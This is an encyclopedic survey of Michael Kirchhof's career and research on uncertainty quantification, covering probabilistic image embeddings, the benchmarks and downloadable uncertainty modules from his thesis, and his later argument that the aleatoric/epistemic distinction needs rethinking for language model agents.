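# Michael Kirchhof: career and research on uncertainty in machine learning

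## Career, collaborators and the basic ideas of uncertainty quantification

Michael Kirchhof is a research scientist at Apple who works on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. This means estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong, or how many other outputs are plausible. For example, a model that classifies medical scans is more useful to a doctor if it also estimates how reliable each result is. Kirchhof first worked on such estimates for image models, during a doctorate at the University of Tübingen that ended in 2024, and has since worked mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

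Kirchhof's research began with a problem described in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024): researchers keep publishing methods with higher benchmark scores, but practitioners still shy away from them. Most projects start from a model that somebody else has trained. The model comes without uncertainty estimates, and adding them is difficult and expensive. Kirchhof planned to train the estimates once, on a large scale, and let people download them with the model.

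### Education and posts

According to Kirchhof's Tübingen home page, *Michael Kirchhof*, Kirchhof earned a BSc (2018) and an MSc (2021) in statistics, both with distinction, from TU Dortmund University, with an emphasis on probabilistic modelling and machine learning. Between the two degrees, in 2019, Kirchhof was a research intern at the BMW Group in Munich. Kirchhof began a doctorate in computer science in 2021 within the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems. On the same page, Kirchhof describes proving things in theory and then scaling them up to large datasets, an approach that fits the statistical background.

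Enkelejda Kasneci and Seong Joon Oh supervised Kirchhof's doctorate. Kasneci co-wrote all four papers that make up the thesis, and Oh, who came to Tübingen while the doctorate was under way, co-wrote the last three. Oh was already an author of what Kirchhof calls the first paper on probabilistic embeddings, the technique at the centre of the thesis. Wieland Brendel, the third member of the advisory committee, gave feedback on the papers. The official reviewers were Kasneci and Philipp Hennig, who volunteered as the independent reviewer. The German Research Foundation funded the work, and Kirchhof passed the oral examination on 17 June 2024.

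By December 2024 Kirchhof (2025) had moved to Apple and was announcing two workshop papers with colleagues there on uncertainty in language models. Kirchhof's profile on the social network Bluesky reads "Research Scientist at Apple for uncertainty quantification". In November 2025 Kirchhof advertised internships in Paris with the Apple team on uncertainty quantification, calibration, reinforcement learning and Bayesian experimental design (choosing which question to ask next to learn the most from the answer).

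Kirchhof appears to have still been at Apple in the summer of 2026. Apple's *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026* (2026), dated 4 July, lists outside authors with their university in brackets but lists no university for Kirchhof. A few months earlier, Apple's *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026* (2026) listed Kirchhof among the company's reviewers for that conference.

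The researcher at Apple shares his name with an older Michael Kirchhof, who took a doctorate at RWTH Aachen University in 2005 and wrote about software for smart homes. Crediting the Apple researcher with papers from the 2000s is an error. The computer science bibliography dblp separates the two under *Michael Kirchhof 0001*. The database csauthors.net also separates them, and its entry *Michael Kirchhof* for the Apple researcher has at least 21 items, the earliest from 2021.

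### Co-authors

Most of Kirchhof's joint work in Tübingen was about images. Karsten Roth, then a doctoral student specialising in how models represent images, and Zeynep Akata worked with Kirchhof on the earliest thesis paper. Bálint Mucsányi wrote a master's thesis under Kirchhof's supervision and became a regular co-author on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing uncertainty methods. Mark Collier worked on the paper that scaled the uncertainty estimates up to large models. Kirchhof also worked with Gjergji Kasneci, Tobias Leemann and Yao Rong on how to explain what a trained model does. Gjergji and Enkelejda Kasneci were the two co-authors of the 2025 position paper on language model agents, which Kirchhof presented as a reflection from the end of the doctorate.

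Kirchhof's papers at Apple fall into two loose groups, judging by their co-authors. Sinead Williamson and Adam Goliński are on almost all the papers about uncertainty in language models. Preetum Nakkiran and Arwen Bradley joined them for one of these. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a language model's confidence matches the meaning of its answers as well as the individual words. The second group, with Tom Rainforth at Oxford, concerns how a language model should choose questions to gather information.

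The other group, around Marco Cuturi, Pierre Ablin and Louis Béthune, works on how models generate images and text and on what small models can store. In *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2025) studied language models that start from a row of blanks and fill in several at a time. They used reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, to learn which blanks to fill at each step. In *LaCy*, Ujváry, Béthune and colleagues (2026), with Kirchhof as last author, studied which pieces of text a small language model should learn to produce itself and which it should hand over to a larger model or a database. This is related to uncertainty because the small model has to recognise where it would go wrong.

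Kirchhof has continued to work with researchers in Tübingen. Luca Füger, a master's student in Oh's group there, describes in *Luca Füger* writing a thesis on uncertainty in language models in collaboration with Kirchhof at Apple. *SelfReflect*, which Kirchhof wrote with colleagues including Füger and Oh, tests whether language models can describe the range of answers they would give.

In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work. Kirchhof is first author of all four thesis papers and, since then, of the position paper, *SelfReflect* and a paper on image generation. On most of the other Apple papers Kirchhof is one of several contributors, so those papers are not a reliable guide to Kirchhof's own research agenda.

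### Papers away from the main line

The bibliography in ML Anthology's *Kirchhof, Michael* also includes work that is not mainly about uncertainty estimates. The earliest is pRSL (2021), a method for tasks where one input can have several labels. It combines the outputs of several classifiers by learning probabilistic rules that a person can read. In 2023, Leemann, Kirchhof and co-authors asked when concept-based explanations of a trained model are identifiable, meaning that only one set of concepts is correct.

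*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from the same year by Mucsányi, Kirchhof, Elisa Nguyen, Alexander Rubinstein and Oh, covers uncertainty among other subjects. Shielded Diffusion (2025) is a technique that steers image generators away from a given set of images during generation, so that the results are new and varied.

Hadi Pouransari led the paper on pretraining with hierarchical memories, which appeared at ICLR 2026. Pouransari, Kirchhof and their co-authors noted that a language model keeps all its facts in one big block of parameters. To separate rare facts from common knowledge, they added a large bank of memory parameters, from which the model uses only those that suit the context.

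### A clear penguin and an ambiguous one

Kirchhof opens the thesis with two photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. One clearly shows a penguin, while the other shows a penguin so unclearly that it could be mistaken for a seal or maybe a beaver. These two photographs can illustrate all the basic terms.

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a label $y$, such as "penguin". Uncertainty quantification adds a function $u$ that takes the same image and returns a number $u(x)$, which should be low for a clear photograph of a penguin and high for an ambiguous one. A program can then decline to classify an ambiguous photograph until the user supplies a better one. Similar numbers help to spot anomalous data and to choose which images to send to a human for labelling.

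Textbooks usually give two reasons why a model might be unsure about a photograph. The first, *aleatoric uncertainty*, lies in the data, and no amount of training removes it. An ambiguous photograph does not contain enough information to settle what it shows, even for a human expert. Such pictures are common. Kirchhof cites Beyer and colleagues (2020), who found that people disagree about the class of 29.9% of the images in ImageNet's standard benchmark. Those are mostly decent photographs from the internet. Schmarje and colleagues (2022) looked at pictures from sources such as medical scanners and surveillance cameras on farms. Even in their best real-world dataset, which had only four classes, the disagreement rate was 92.2%.

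*Epistemic uncertainty* is the model's own lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. A model trained on thousands of images of dogs and hardly any of birds may well assign the clear penguin photograph 50% penguin, 30% seal and 20% beaver. A well-trained model could give the same percentages for the ambiguous photograph. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Adding penguin images to the training data will fix the first model but won't resolve the ambiguity in the second photograph.

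The textbook distinction is not always clear-cut. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only as long as the program has just that one photograph. If it asks the user for a clearer picture, as Kirchhof proposes in the thesis, the uncertainty may disappear. In May 2025 Kirchhof announced a blog post, written with colleagues, on how different schools of thought about the two terms contradict each other.

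### Embeddings, and where the uncertainty gets lost

Modern image models label a picture in two steps. An encoder $e$ first turns the image into a long list of numbers, a vector $z = e(x)$, and a much smaller classifier $c$ then turns the vector into a label, so that $f(x) = c(e(x))$. The vector is called the image's *embedding* or representation. Training places the embeddings of images with similar content close together, so penguins are near seals and far from lorries.

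Training the encoder takes the most computation. Developers do it once on a huge image collection (the larger version of ImageNet that Kirchhof uses has 14.2 million images in about 21,800 classes), and others reuse the encoder to search for similar pictures or to learn a new task from a few examples.

The encoder assigns the clear penguin and the ambiguous penguin each a single exact point on the map, so a program that uses the embeddings later cannot detect that one of the points is little better than a guess. A *probabilistic embedding* replaces the point with a probability distribution. The clear penguin then occupies a small spot, and the ambiguous one occupies a wide patch that covers penguins, seals and beavers. The width of the patch serves as $u(x)$.

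Several ways to get an uncertainty estimate out of a neural network already existed, and Kirchhof sorts them largely by how much computing they need. One is to treat the network's parameters as uncertain, draw several versions of them and see how much the outputs vary, but this is hard to do for large networks. Another is to train several networks separately and compare their outputs (a deep ensemble), and a third is to switch off random parts of a single network on each run (dropout). The last two work for networks of any depth, but producing ten outputs per image takes ten times as much computing as producing one. Kirchhof chose the option that needs the least computing, an extra module that outputs $u(x)$ in the same pass as the prediction.

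### How to tell whether an uncertainty estimate is any good

Two measures come up again and again in this research, and they reward different things.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred photographs, about eighty of those labels should be correct. Written as a formula, for every confidence level $p$:

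$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

To check this, researchers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. In January 2025, Kirchhof cited an error of 93% for OpenAI's o1 model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. An error that large is only possible if the model was almost always confident and almost always wrong. Kirchhof worried that most users, like the testers, would simply ask the model how sure it is.

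A calibrated model can still give useless confidence estimates. Suppose a model labels 70% of all photographs correctly and reports 70% confidence for every one, whether the photograph is clear or ambiguous. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the mistakes.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures what is missing there. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Say a model labels five photographs, gets two wrong with uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gets three right with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong output has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right output (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is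 5/6, or about 0.83. The model that is "70% sure" of everything gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83. But anyone who read the new scores as probabilities of error would trust the predictions far too much. The ranking may be all that matters for a program that passes its most doubtful cases to a human, but a doctor who has to weigh a 5% risk against a 30% risk also needs calibration.

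Both measures require knowing whether an output was right. This is usually possible for a label but not for an embedding, because nobody can observe the "true" position of a photograph on the model's internal map, let alone the true width of the patch around it. Kirchhof calls these widths "unobservables about unobservables", and he spent a good part of his doctoral work investigating whether they can be checked at all.

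## Doctoral research: uncertainty estimates for image models

Each of the four papers in Kirchhof's thesis offers a different kind of evidence that uncertainty estimates for embeddings are meaningful. The 2022 paper measures whether training with uncertainty improves image search. The first of two 2023 papers proves that the estimates are correct under certain assumptions, and the second compares many estimates with observable errors. The 2024 paper turns the results into a small downloadable module and tests it on new datasets.

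### Images and classes as distributions on a sphere

The work began in deep metric learning, which trains an encoder so that images of the same class end up close together. Many methods give each class a *proxy*, a learned point that stands for the class. Training pulls every image towards its own proxy and away from the others. Encoders usually scale each embedding to length 1, so the map becomes the surface of a sphere and only angles count. If $z$ is the scaled embedding, $p^*$ the proxy of the right class and $s$ the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a standard loss is

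$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z, p^*)/t)}{\sum_c \exp(s(z, p_c)/t)}$$

The sum runs over all classes $c$, and the temperature $t$ controls how much small differences in angle matter. The formula does not account for whether an image of a bird is blurred or sharp.

Kirchhof, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning*, replaced the points with distributions. Each image becomes a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere:

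$$P(z) = C(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa \mu^\top z}$$

Here $\mu$ is the direction of the peak, $\kappa$ is the concentration, and $C(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. A higher $\kappa$ concentrates the probability in a smaller region. The method uses the length of the embedding before scaling to set $\kappa$, so it needs no extra module. The theory is that an image with many typical features of its class produces a longer vector.

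A vMF patch is always round, which fits classes poorly because their images vary more in some features than in others. Male and female cardinals, for example, differ a lot in colour but little in beak shape. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore gave each class a *non-isotropic* vMF distribution, with a separate concentration for every dimension. To compare an image with a class, their loss draws about five points from the image's patch and averages the class's density at those points.

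With such a loss, clear images have more influence on training. Kirchhof and colleagues derived this for a simpler loss, based on the squared distance between unscaled vectors. The gradient with respect to the cosine between an image and its proxy is

$$\frac{2\kappa_p \kappa_z}{t}\,(q - 1)$$

where $\kappa_z$ is the length of the image's vector, $\kappa_p$ that of the proxy, and $q$ the probability that the model gives to the right class. If two images have the same $q$ and one has twice the length, it gets twice the gradient. Poor or mislabelled pictures then do less damage. According to the paper the full loss behaves similarly, but is harder to analyse.

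The evaluation used Recall@1, the share of images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, on classes the encoder had not seen in training. The new loss raised Recall@1 from 63.2% to 64.8% on CUB-200 (photographs of birds) and from 78.8% to 82.1% on CARS-196. The gain was 0.4 points on Stanford Online Products, which has only about five images per class, which makes the shape of a class hard to estimate.

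Flexible class shapes and the lengths of the image vectors, which reflect uncertainty about single images, both seem to contribute to this gain, but the class shapes had the larger measured effect. In a separate comparison, flexible class shapes alone added 2.1 points on CUB-200 and 1.7 on CARS-196, and the vector lengths then added only 0.6 and 0.3. But the simpler squared-distance loss, which uses the lengths and has no flexible shapes, also beat the cosine.

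In the thesis, Kirchhof acknowledges that this paper tested the uncertainties only indirectly and that the vector length might be a side effect of training. Later evidence is more favourable. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that the length tracks both classification accuracy and how far human labellers agree. The length also tracks how novel an image is, so it does not separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Researchers still use vMF embeddings in this way. For example, *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) builds on them to decide whether a picture shows anyone in a gallery of known identities.

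### What a correct embedding is

Kirchhof recalls in the thesis that a visitor to the 2022 conference poster asked how anyone could know that these variances were correct. Answering this first required defining what "correct" meant for a variance.

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues assumed that a hidden vector $z$, the *latent*, describes what is in a scene, and that an unknown process turns it into an image $x$. They proved that a common training method, InfoNCE, recovers the latents up to a rotation of the sphere they lie on. Their proof requires that each image could have come from only one latent, but a blurred or cropped photograph could have come from several.

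In *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) allowed the process to lose information, so one latent can produce many images and one image can have many possible latents. The *posterior* $P(Z|X)$ is the probability of each latent given the image. A probabilistic embedding $Q(Z|X)$ is correct if it equals this posterior. The ambiguous penguin photograph has a wide posterior, which even a perfect model could not shrink.

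The encoder never sees the posterior. It learns from comparisons through a loss called MCInfoNCE (MC for Monte Carlo, because it uses random draws):

$$L = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{\kappa_{pos} z^\top z^+}}{\frac{1}{M} e^{\kappa_{pos} z^\top z^+} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\kappa_{pos} z^\top z_m^-}}\right]$$

Each comparison uses a reference image, a similar image (the positive, such as another crop of the same photograph) and $M$ unrelated images (the negatives). The encoder outputs a patch for each image, and $z$, $z^+$ and $z_m^-$ are points drawn from those patches. The numerator is large when the reference and the positive are close. The denominator adds the closeness of the reference to the negatives, so the fraction is largest when the positive is near and the negatives are far away. The constant $\kappa_{pos}$ sets how close two latents must be to count as similar. The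 expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the fraction over the draws, and the minus logarithm turns a large average into a small loss.

Ordinary InfoNCE uses the same fraction, but with fixed points instead of random draws. The encoder learns how wide to make each patch from the draws. If the patch of an ambiguous image is too narrow and its partner lies elsewhere, every draw misses, and the logarithm makes the loss very large. If the patch of a clear image is too wide, many draws miss that would have landed close to the partner with a narrower patch.

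The proof has three steps:

1. With infinitely many negatives, the loss reaches its minimum when the encoder's distributions give every pair of images the right chance of being a positive pair.
2. For vMF distributions, this chance depends only on the angle between the two peaks and on the two concentrations.
3. The chances can match for all pairs only if all the angles and concentrations match. Equal angles everywhere mean that the learned sphere is a rotated copy of the true one.

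The encoder's peaks therefore match the true ones after a single rotation of the whole sphere, and its concentrations equal the true ones. It recovers the true amount of ambiguity in each image using only comparisons.

The argument relies on strong assumptions. The latents must lie evenly on a sphere, the true posteriors must be vMF distributions, $\kappa_{pos}$ must be known (in practice, researchers tune it), and training must find the best possible solution. A photograph that could show either a penguin or a lorry would have a posterior with two peaks, which a vMF distribution cannot represent. Kirchhof expects the argument to extend to such cases but left out the technical details. Theorists still use this idealised setting. For example, *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) also places latents evenly on a sphere and draws the positives from a vMF distribution.

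### From simulation to human labels

Kirchhof and colleagues checked the proof in a simulation where they set the true posteriors themselves, using random networks and a ten-dimensional latent space. For ambiguous inputs, the rank correlation between learned and true values was 0.99 for the posteriors' positions and 0.82 for their concentrations (1 means the same order). For clear inputs, the correlation for concentrations fell to 0.64 and the encoder was much too confident, because a limited number of draws gives a biased estimate of the loss. When the true posteriors had a different shape from the one the encoder assumed, it still ranked their concentrations roughly correctly.

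They then used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each. The learned uncertainty tended to be higher for images that people disagreed about more, but its rank correlation with disagreement was only 0.29, compared with 0.68 for cropping, which removes information in a controlled way.

Judging by the rival losses, success in the simulation was a poor guide to agreement with people. Hedged instance embeddings, Oh's earlier method, failed to recover the concentrations in the simulation (−0.02) but scored 0.28 on the human labels, about the same as MCInfoNCE. A round version of the 2022 loss ordered the concentrations best in the simulation (0.92) but did worst on the human labels (0.14).

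In the simulation, a separate, randomly initialised network learns the widths, so they can't be an accident of vector length. Kirchhof counts this as a strength of the paper in his thesis, but it doesn't apply to CIFAR-10H, where he and his colleagues again used the length of the embedding as its concentration.

Others have since built probabilistic versions of the same training method. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) uses a different distribution on the sphere and adds a penalty that keeps it from becoming too narrow. Its method matched or beat ordinary point embeddings in classification accuracy.

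### A benchmark that needs no uncertainty labels

Few datasets have 50 labels per image, so this kind of check does not scale. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), in *URL*, looked for a test that works on any dataset with ordinary class labels. (URL stands for uncertainty-aware representation learning.)

They treated an embedding as a decision that is wrong if the image's nearest neighbour belongs to another class, the same criterion as in Recall@1. They computed the AUROC for this error and called it R-AUROC, for representation AUROC.

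Suppose four images have uncertainties of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first and third have a nearest neighbour of the wrong class. Pairing each of these two with each of the other two gives four pairs. In each pair, the image with the wrong neighbour should have the higher uncertainty. This holds for three of the four pairs, because 0.9 is higher than both 0.6 and 0.1, while 0.4 is higher than 0.1 but not 0.6. The R-AUROC is therefore 0.75.

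The benchmark trains a model on ImageNet and measures R-AUROC on birds, cars and products from classes not used in training. Kirchhof and colleagues tested eleven estimators, including MCInfoNCE, both versions of the 2022 loss, ensembles and dropout, each on two types of network. MCInfoNCE had the best average score, 0.569, which is not far above chance. A network trained directly on the test classes reached 0.68.

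Models that gave good uncertainty estimates on their training classes were hardly more likely to give good ones on new datasets. Most models scored above 0.7 on ImageNet, but the rank correlation between that score and the score on new datasets was 0.09. A developer who picked a model for new data by its ImageNet score would be choosing almost at random.

On five datasets with several human labels per image, models with a higher R-AUROC tended to order images by uncertainty more like people did, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't conflict with the 0.29 for single images on CIFAR-10H. It supports using R-AUROC as a cheap substitute for human labels when choosing between models.

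In 15 of the 22 combinations of estimator and network, the settings that improved the uncertainty estimates, as measured by R-AUROC, tended to lower Recall@1. In one extreme case, a 0.01 gain in R-AUROC came with a 0.21 drop in Recall@1. The thesis attributes the conflict to the shared encoder, because the uncertainty task and the main task pull its parameters in different directions.

### Pretrained Visual Uncertainties

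Loss prediction, an older method from regression problems, had come within 0.001 of MCInfoNCE on the benchmark. A small module $u$ reads the embedding $e(x)$ and predicts how large the model's own loss will be on that image:

$$L = \left(u(e(x)) - L_{task}(y, f(x))\right)^2$$

*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) uses loss prediction as the basis for a downloadable uncertainty module, because it is simple and adapts to whatever loss a user has. To prevent conflict with the main task, a *StopGrad* keeps the module's gradients from reaching the encoder. The module can learn from the embeddings but cannot change them, so adding it does not affect the main task.

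The barrier also made training much faster. Since the encoder stays fixed, the team could compute all embeddings once, store them, and train the module on the stored copies. For a large model and seven passes through ImageNet-21k, this took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one GPU instead of 18 days.

They also changed the loss. The final version compares two images at a time and trains the model to give a higher score to the one with the larger task loss. The scores therefore don't depend on the scale of any particular loss, but they only rank the images. To get a probability of error, a user has to calibrate the scores on the new task.

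The module gave useful scores on eleven of twelve unseen datasets. The table compares some of these results with an obvious alternative, which is to keep the original classifier and use the entropy of its class probabilities (how evenly they are spread).

| Dataset | R-AUROC of the module | R-AUROC of classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (training data) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101 | 0.758 | 0.808 |
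| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CUB-200 | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| CARS-196 | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Street View House Numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |

The module does better than the entropy on seven of the twelve unseen datasets and worse on the other five. Its advantage is mostly practical, because the classifier has 17 million parameters and exists only for models trained to classify.

Theory gives a reason to expect loss predictors and a classifier's own uncertainty estimates to perform similarly. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, proved that a loss predictor can improve on a model's own estimate only where the model fails *multicalibration*, which means calibration within many subgroups of the data as well as overall. If the classifier is well calibrated in this sense, an extra module can add little. The theorem concerns squared error, not rankings,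 so it does not strictly explain the table. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to classifiers that may decline to answer.

The scores can still be useful. In an image search on pet photographs, 22.8% of queries returned a wrong match. Refusing the most uncertain tenth of queries reduced this to 19.6%, and also removing the most uncertain tenth of the database reduced it to 16.3%.

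### Are the scores purely aleatoric?

Kirchhof argues in the thesis that the module captures aleatoric uncertainty "exclusively". The paper's own text is a little more careful and has "primarily". There are three pieces of evidence:

- Scores were higher for ImageNet photographs that people found ambiguous, with an AUROC of 0.701.
- Scores rose as the team blurred images, covered parts of them, added noise or zoomed in.
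- Scores on unseen datasets had almost the same distribution as on the training data. An AUROC for telling the two apart came to 0.503, practically a coin toss.

The human labels show that ambiguity contributes to the score, but they don't rule out other factors. The evidence from the altered images is less clear, because the module had been trained on none of these changes except zooming, so unfamiliarity could also have raised the scores. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third result, which is good but limited evidence. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher on new data, but the new data were ordinary photographs, much like those in ImageNet-21k.

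In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the published modules on satellite and aerial images, a larger shift from the training data. The scores became unreliable, although the embeddings transferred about as well as those trained on such images. This counts against the original paper's broader claim that the scores measure an image's ambiguity both inside and outside the training distribution. It does not make the scores epistemic, since they may simply be wrong on unfamiliar images.

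The method worked better with newly trained modules than with the downloaded weights. When Kondylatos and colleagues trained modules on aerial and satellite images, the uncertainty scores worked for unseen regions and tasks, especially when the images had a similar resolution. They also extended R-AUROC to images with several labels and to maps that label every pixel.

### Later methods and specialised uncertainties

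Much of the later work is on models that embed images and text together. It often starts, as Kirchhof did, from a finished model that is too expensive to retrain. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds distributions to such models with Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty depends on the distance to known data. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026) learns how image and text embeddings occur together and uses this to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *ViLU* (2025) predicts errors from image and text jointly and uses image-only loss predictors as a baseline.

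A single number per image also can't show which part of the image is uncertain, such as one hidden corner of an otherwise clear photograph. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) contrasts probabilistic embeddings with its own approach, which hides part of an image and estimates uncertainty separately for each hidden position.

Kirchhof ends the thesis by proposing to stop looking for one uncertainty estimate that serves every purpose. One reason is that, in the earlier benchmark, estimators that were good at detecting unfamiliar images were often poor at ranking errors within a new dataset, and vice versa. He also took up this theme in a separate benchmark with Mucsányi and Oh.

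In his thesis, Kirchhof suggests that users first state what they want to predict, then choose a loss for it and train a module to predict that loss. For example, a user who wants to detect unfamiliar images would train the module to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, while a user who wants to avoid wrong labels would train it on classification errors. Neither user would have to decide whether the resulting number is aleatoric or epistemic. Kirchhof already considered that distinction unsatisfactory because epistemic uncertainty had no precise definition.

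## The argument for rethinking uncertainty in language model agents

By the end of his doctorate, Kirchhof had given up on a single uncertainty estimate for every purpose. In two texts from 2025, he and his coauthors Gjergji and Enkelejda Kasneci went further and questioned the textbook categories of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, which appeared at ICLR in April, collects definitions from the literature that contradict each other. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents*, a paper for ICML, reuses most of that material and adds proposals for LLM agents, which are language models that converse with a user or call tools over several steps.

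### A coin, a straight line and a chatbot

Suppose a learner has to predict a coin toss. After some training, it assigns a probability of one half to a coin that always lands heads and one half to a coin that always lands tails. Is its epistemic uncertainty high or low?

One school measures disagreement between the candidates. Let $\theta$ be a coin's chance of heads, $y$ the result of the toss and $Q$ the learner's belief about $\theta$. The total uncertainty then splits into two terms:

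$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{Q}[P(y \mid \theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[H(P(y \mid \theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair toss and 0 for a certain outcome. $I$ is the mutual information, or how much the learner would find out about the toss by knowing the coin. The learner's averaged prediction is 50% heads, so the total is 1 bit. Each candidate coin is perfectly predictable, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the epistemic term is 1 bit, its maximum. Now take a learner that finds every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally plausible. Its total is also 1 bit, but most of its candidate coins are unpredictable even if $\theta$ is known. Their average entropy, the aleatoric term, is about 0.72 bits, so the epistemic term is only about 0.28 bits.

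By this measure, the learner that has narrowed the options down to two has more epistemic uncertainty than the one that has ruled nothing out. In 2023, Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms that give the opposite order, because under them epistemic uncertainty shrinks with the set of plausible models. It is then close to zero for two candidates and largest for the uniform belief. Other researchers measure how far an input lies from the training data, so for them the example has no fixed answer. Kirchhof and colleagues admit that a belief in exactly 0 or 1 is extreme, but the conflict also arises for milder splits.

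Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. A straight line fitted to curved data will have some error no matter how much data there is. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of the chosen kind still gets wrong, which includes this error. Others define it as noise in the data, which excludes this error because a curved model would remove it. Many methods compute epistemic uncertainty as the total minus the aleatoric part, so the choice of definition changes both numbers. It also affects practice, because a developer who treats the error as irreducible has little reason to try a better model.

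Unlike the models in these two examples, a chatbot can change its own input. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The conversation doesn't contain enough information to determine the date, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. If the chatbot decides to answer without asking, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues adapted this argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote about engineering in 2009 and concluded that the labels depend only on which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

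Researchers could resolve the coin and line examples by agreeing on definitions. The chatbot example is harder, because the label changes even if everyone agrees that "epistemic" means "reducible".

### Two estimates that move together

The main empirical support comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods for image classifiers. Twelve of these produce a range of predictions per image, so the formula above applies to them. In an ensemble, for example, the networks take the place of the candidate coins. If every network gives 50% penguin and 50% seal, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of them are sure of a penguin and the other half are sure of a seal, it is epistemic.

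In practice, the epistemic and aleatoric scores were strongly correlated. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods (the position paper gives 0.8 to 0.999). On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A second decomposition formula did not separate the scores any better. A developer who chose images to label by their epistemic score would often get much the same images by using the aleatoric score.

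Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so a model has less experience with the ambiguous ones and should also have more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this effect explains a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two separate estimators, the entropy of an ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an embedding lies from the training data.

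That pair is weak evidence against the broadest reading of the position paper. If two estimators can be nearly unrelated, the old distinction might still work with better tools. But the team had trained the Mahalanobis method on the same kind and strength of image corruption that it then had to detect, and its lead disappeared when they made the corruption one step stronger. The method may detect those corruptions rather than missing knowledge in general.

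The benchmark covers two classification datasets and models that had finished training on plenty of data. Models trained on little data have more to learn, so their two estimates might separate better. The benchmark does clearly show that the best method depends on the task. Evidential methods, which directly predict a distribution over class probabilities, were best at telling right labels from wrong ones. But they were less accurate classifiers, so they were no longer best when the task was to answer only the safer cases and get as many right as possible.

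This is hard to reconcile with Kirchhof's thesis, which presented the scores of the downloadable uncertainty module as purely aleatoric. If the label depends on a definition and on what the modeller plans to reduce, no score is purely aleatoric by itself. Kirchhof held both views at about the same time, since the module and the benchmark came out in the same month and the thesis lists the benchmark as a side project. This objection does not apply to the 2023 proof, because the proof defines its target exactly, but the claim about the module should be limited to what its tests showed.

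### Can better definitions save the distinction?

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms, but they ask researchers to define them each time and to say what an estimate is for. In discussing counter-positions, their paper accepts that the terms convey a rough intention and remain useful in training, especially for choosing which data to label next.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that two words cannot cover everything researchers want to measure, but they offer a full replacement. Their starting point is a decision. Let $\ell(a, z)$ be the loss from action $a$ if the truth is $z$. The uncertainty of a belief $p$ is then the loss that someone with this belief expects from the best available action:

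$$h[p] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ell(a, z)]$$

This is the variance under squared-error loss and the entropy under logarithmic loss. The reducible part is how much $h$ should fall after more data. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for gathering data.

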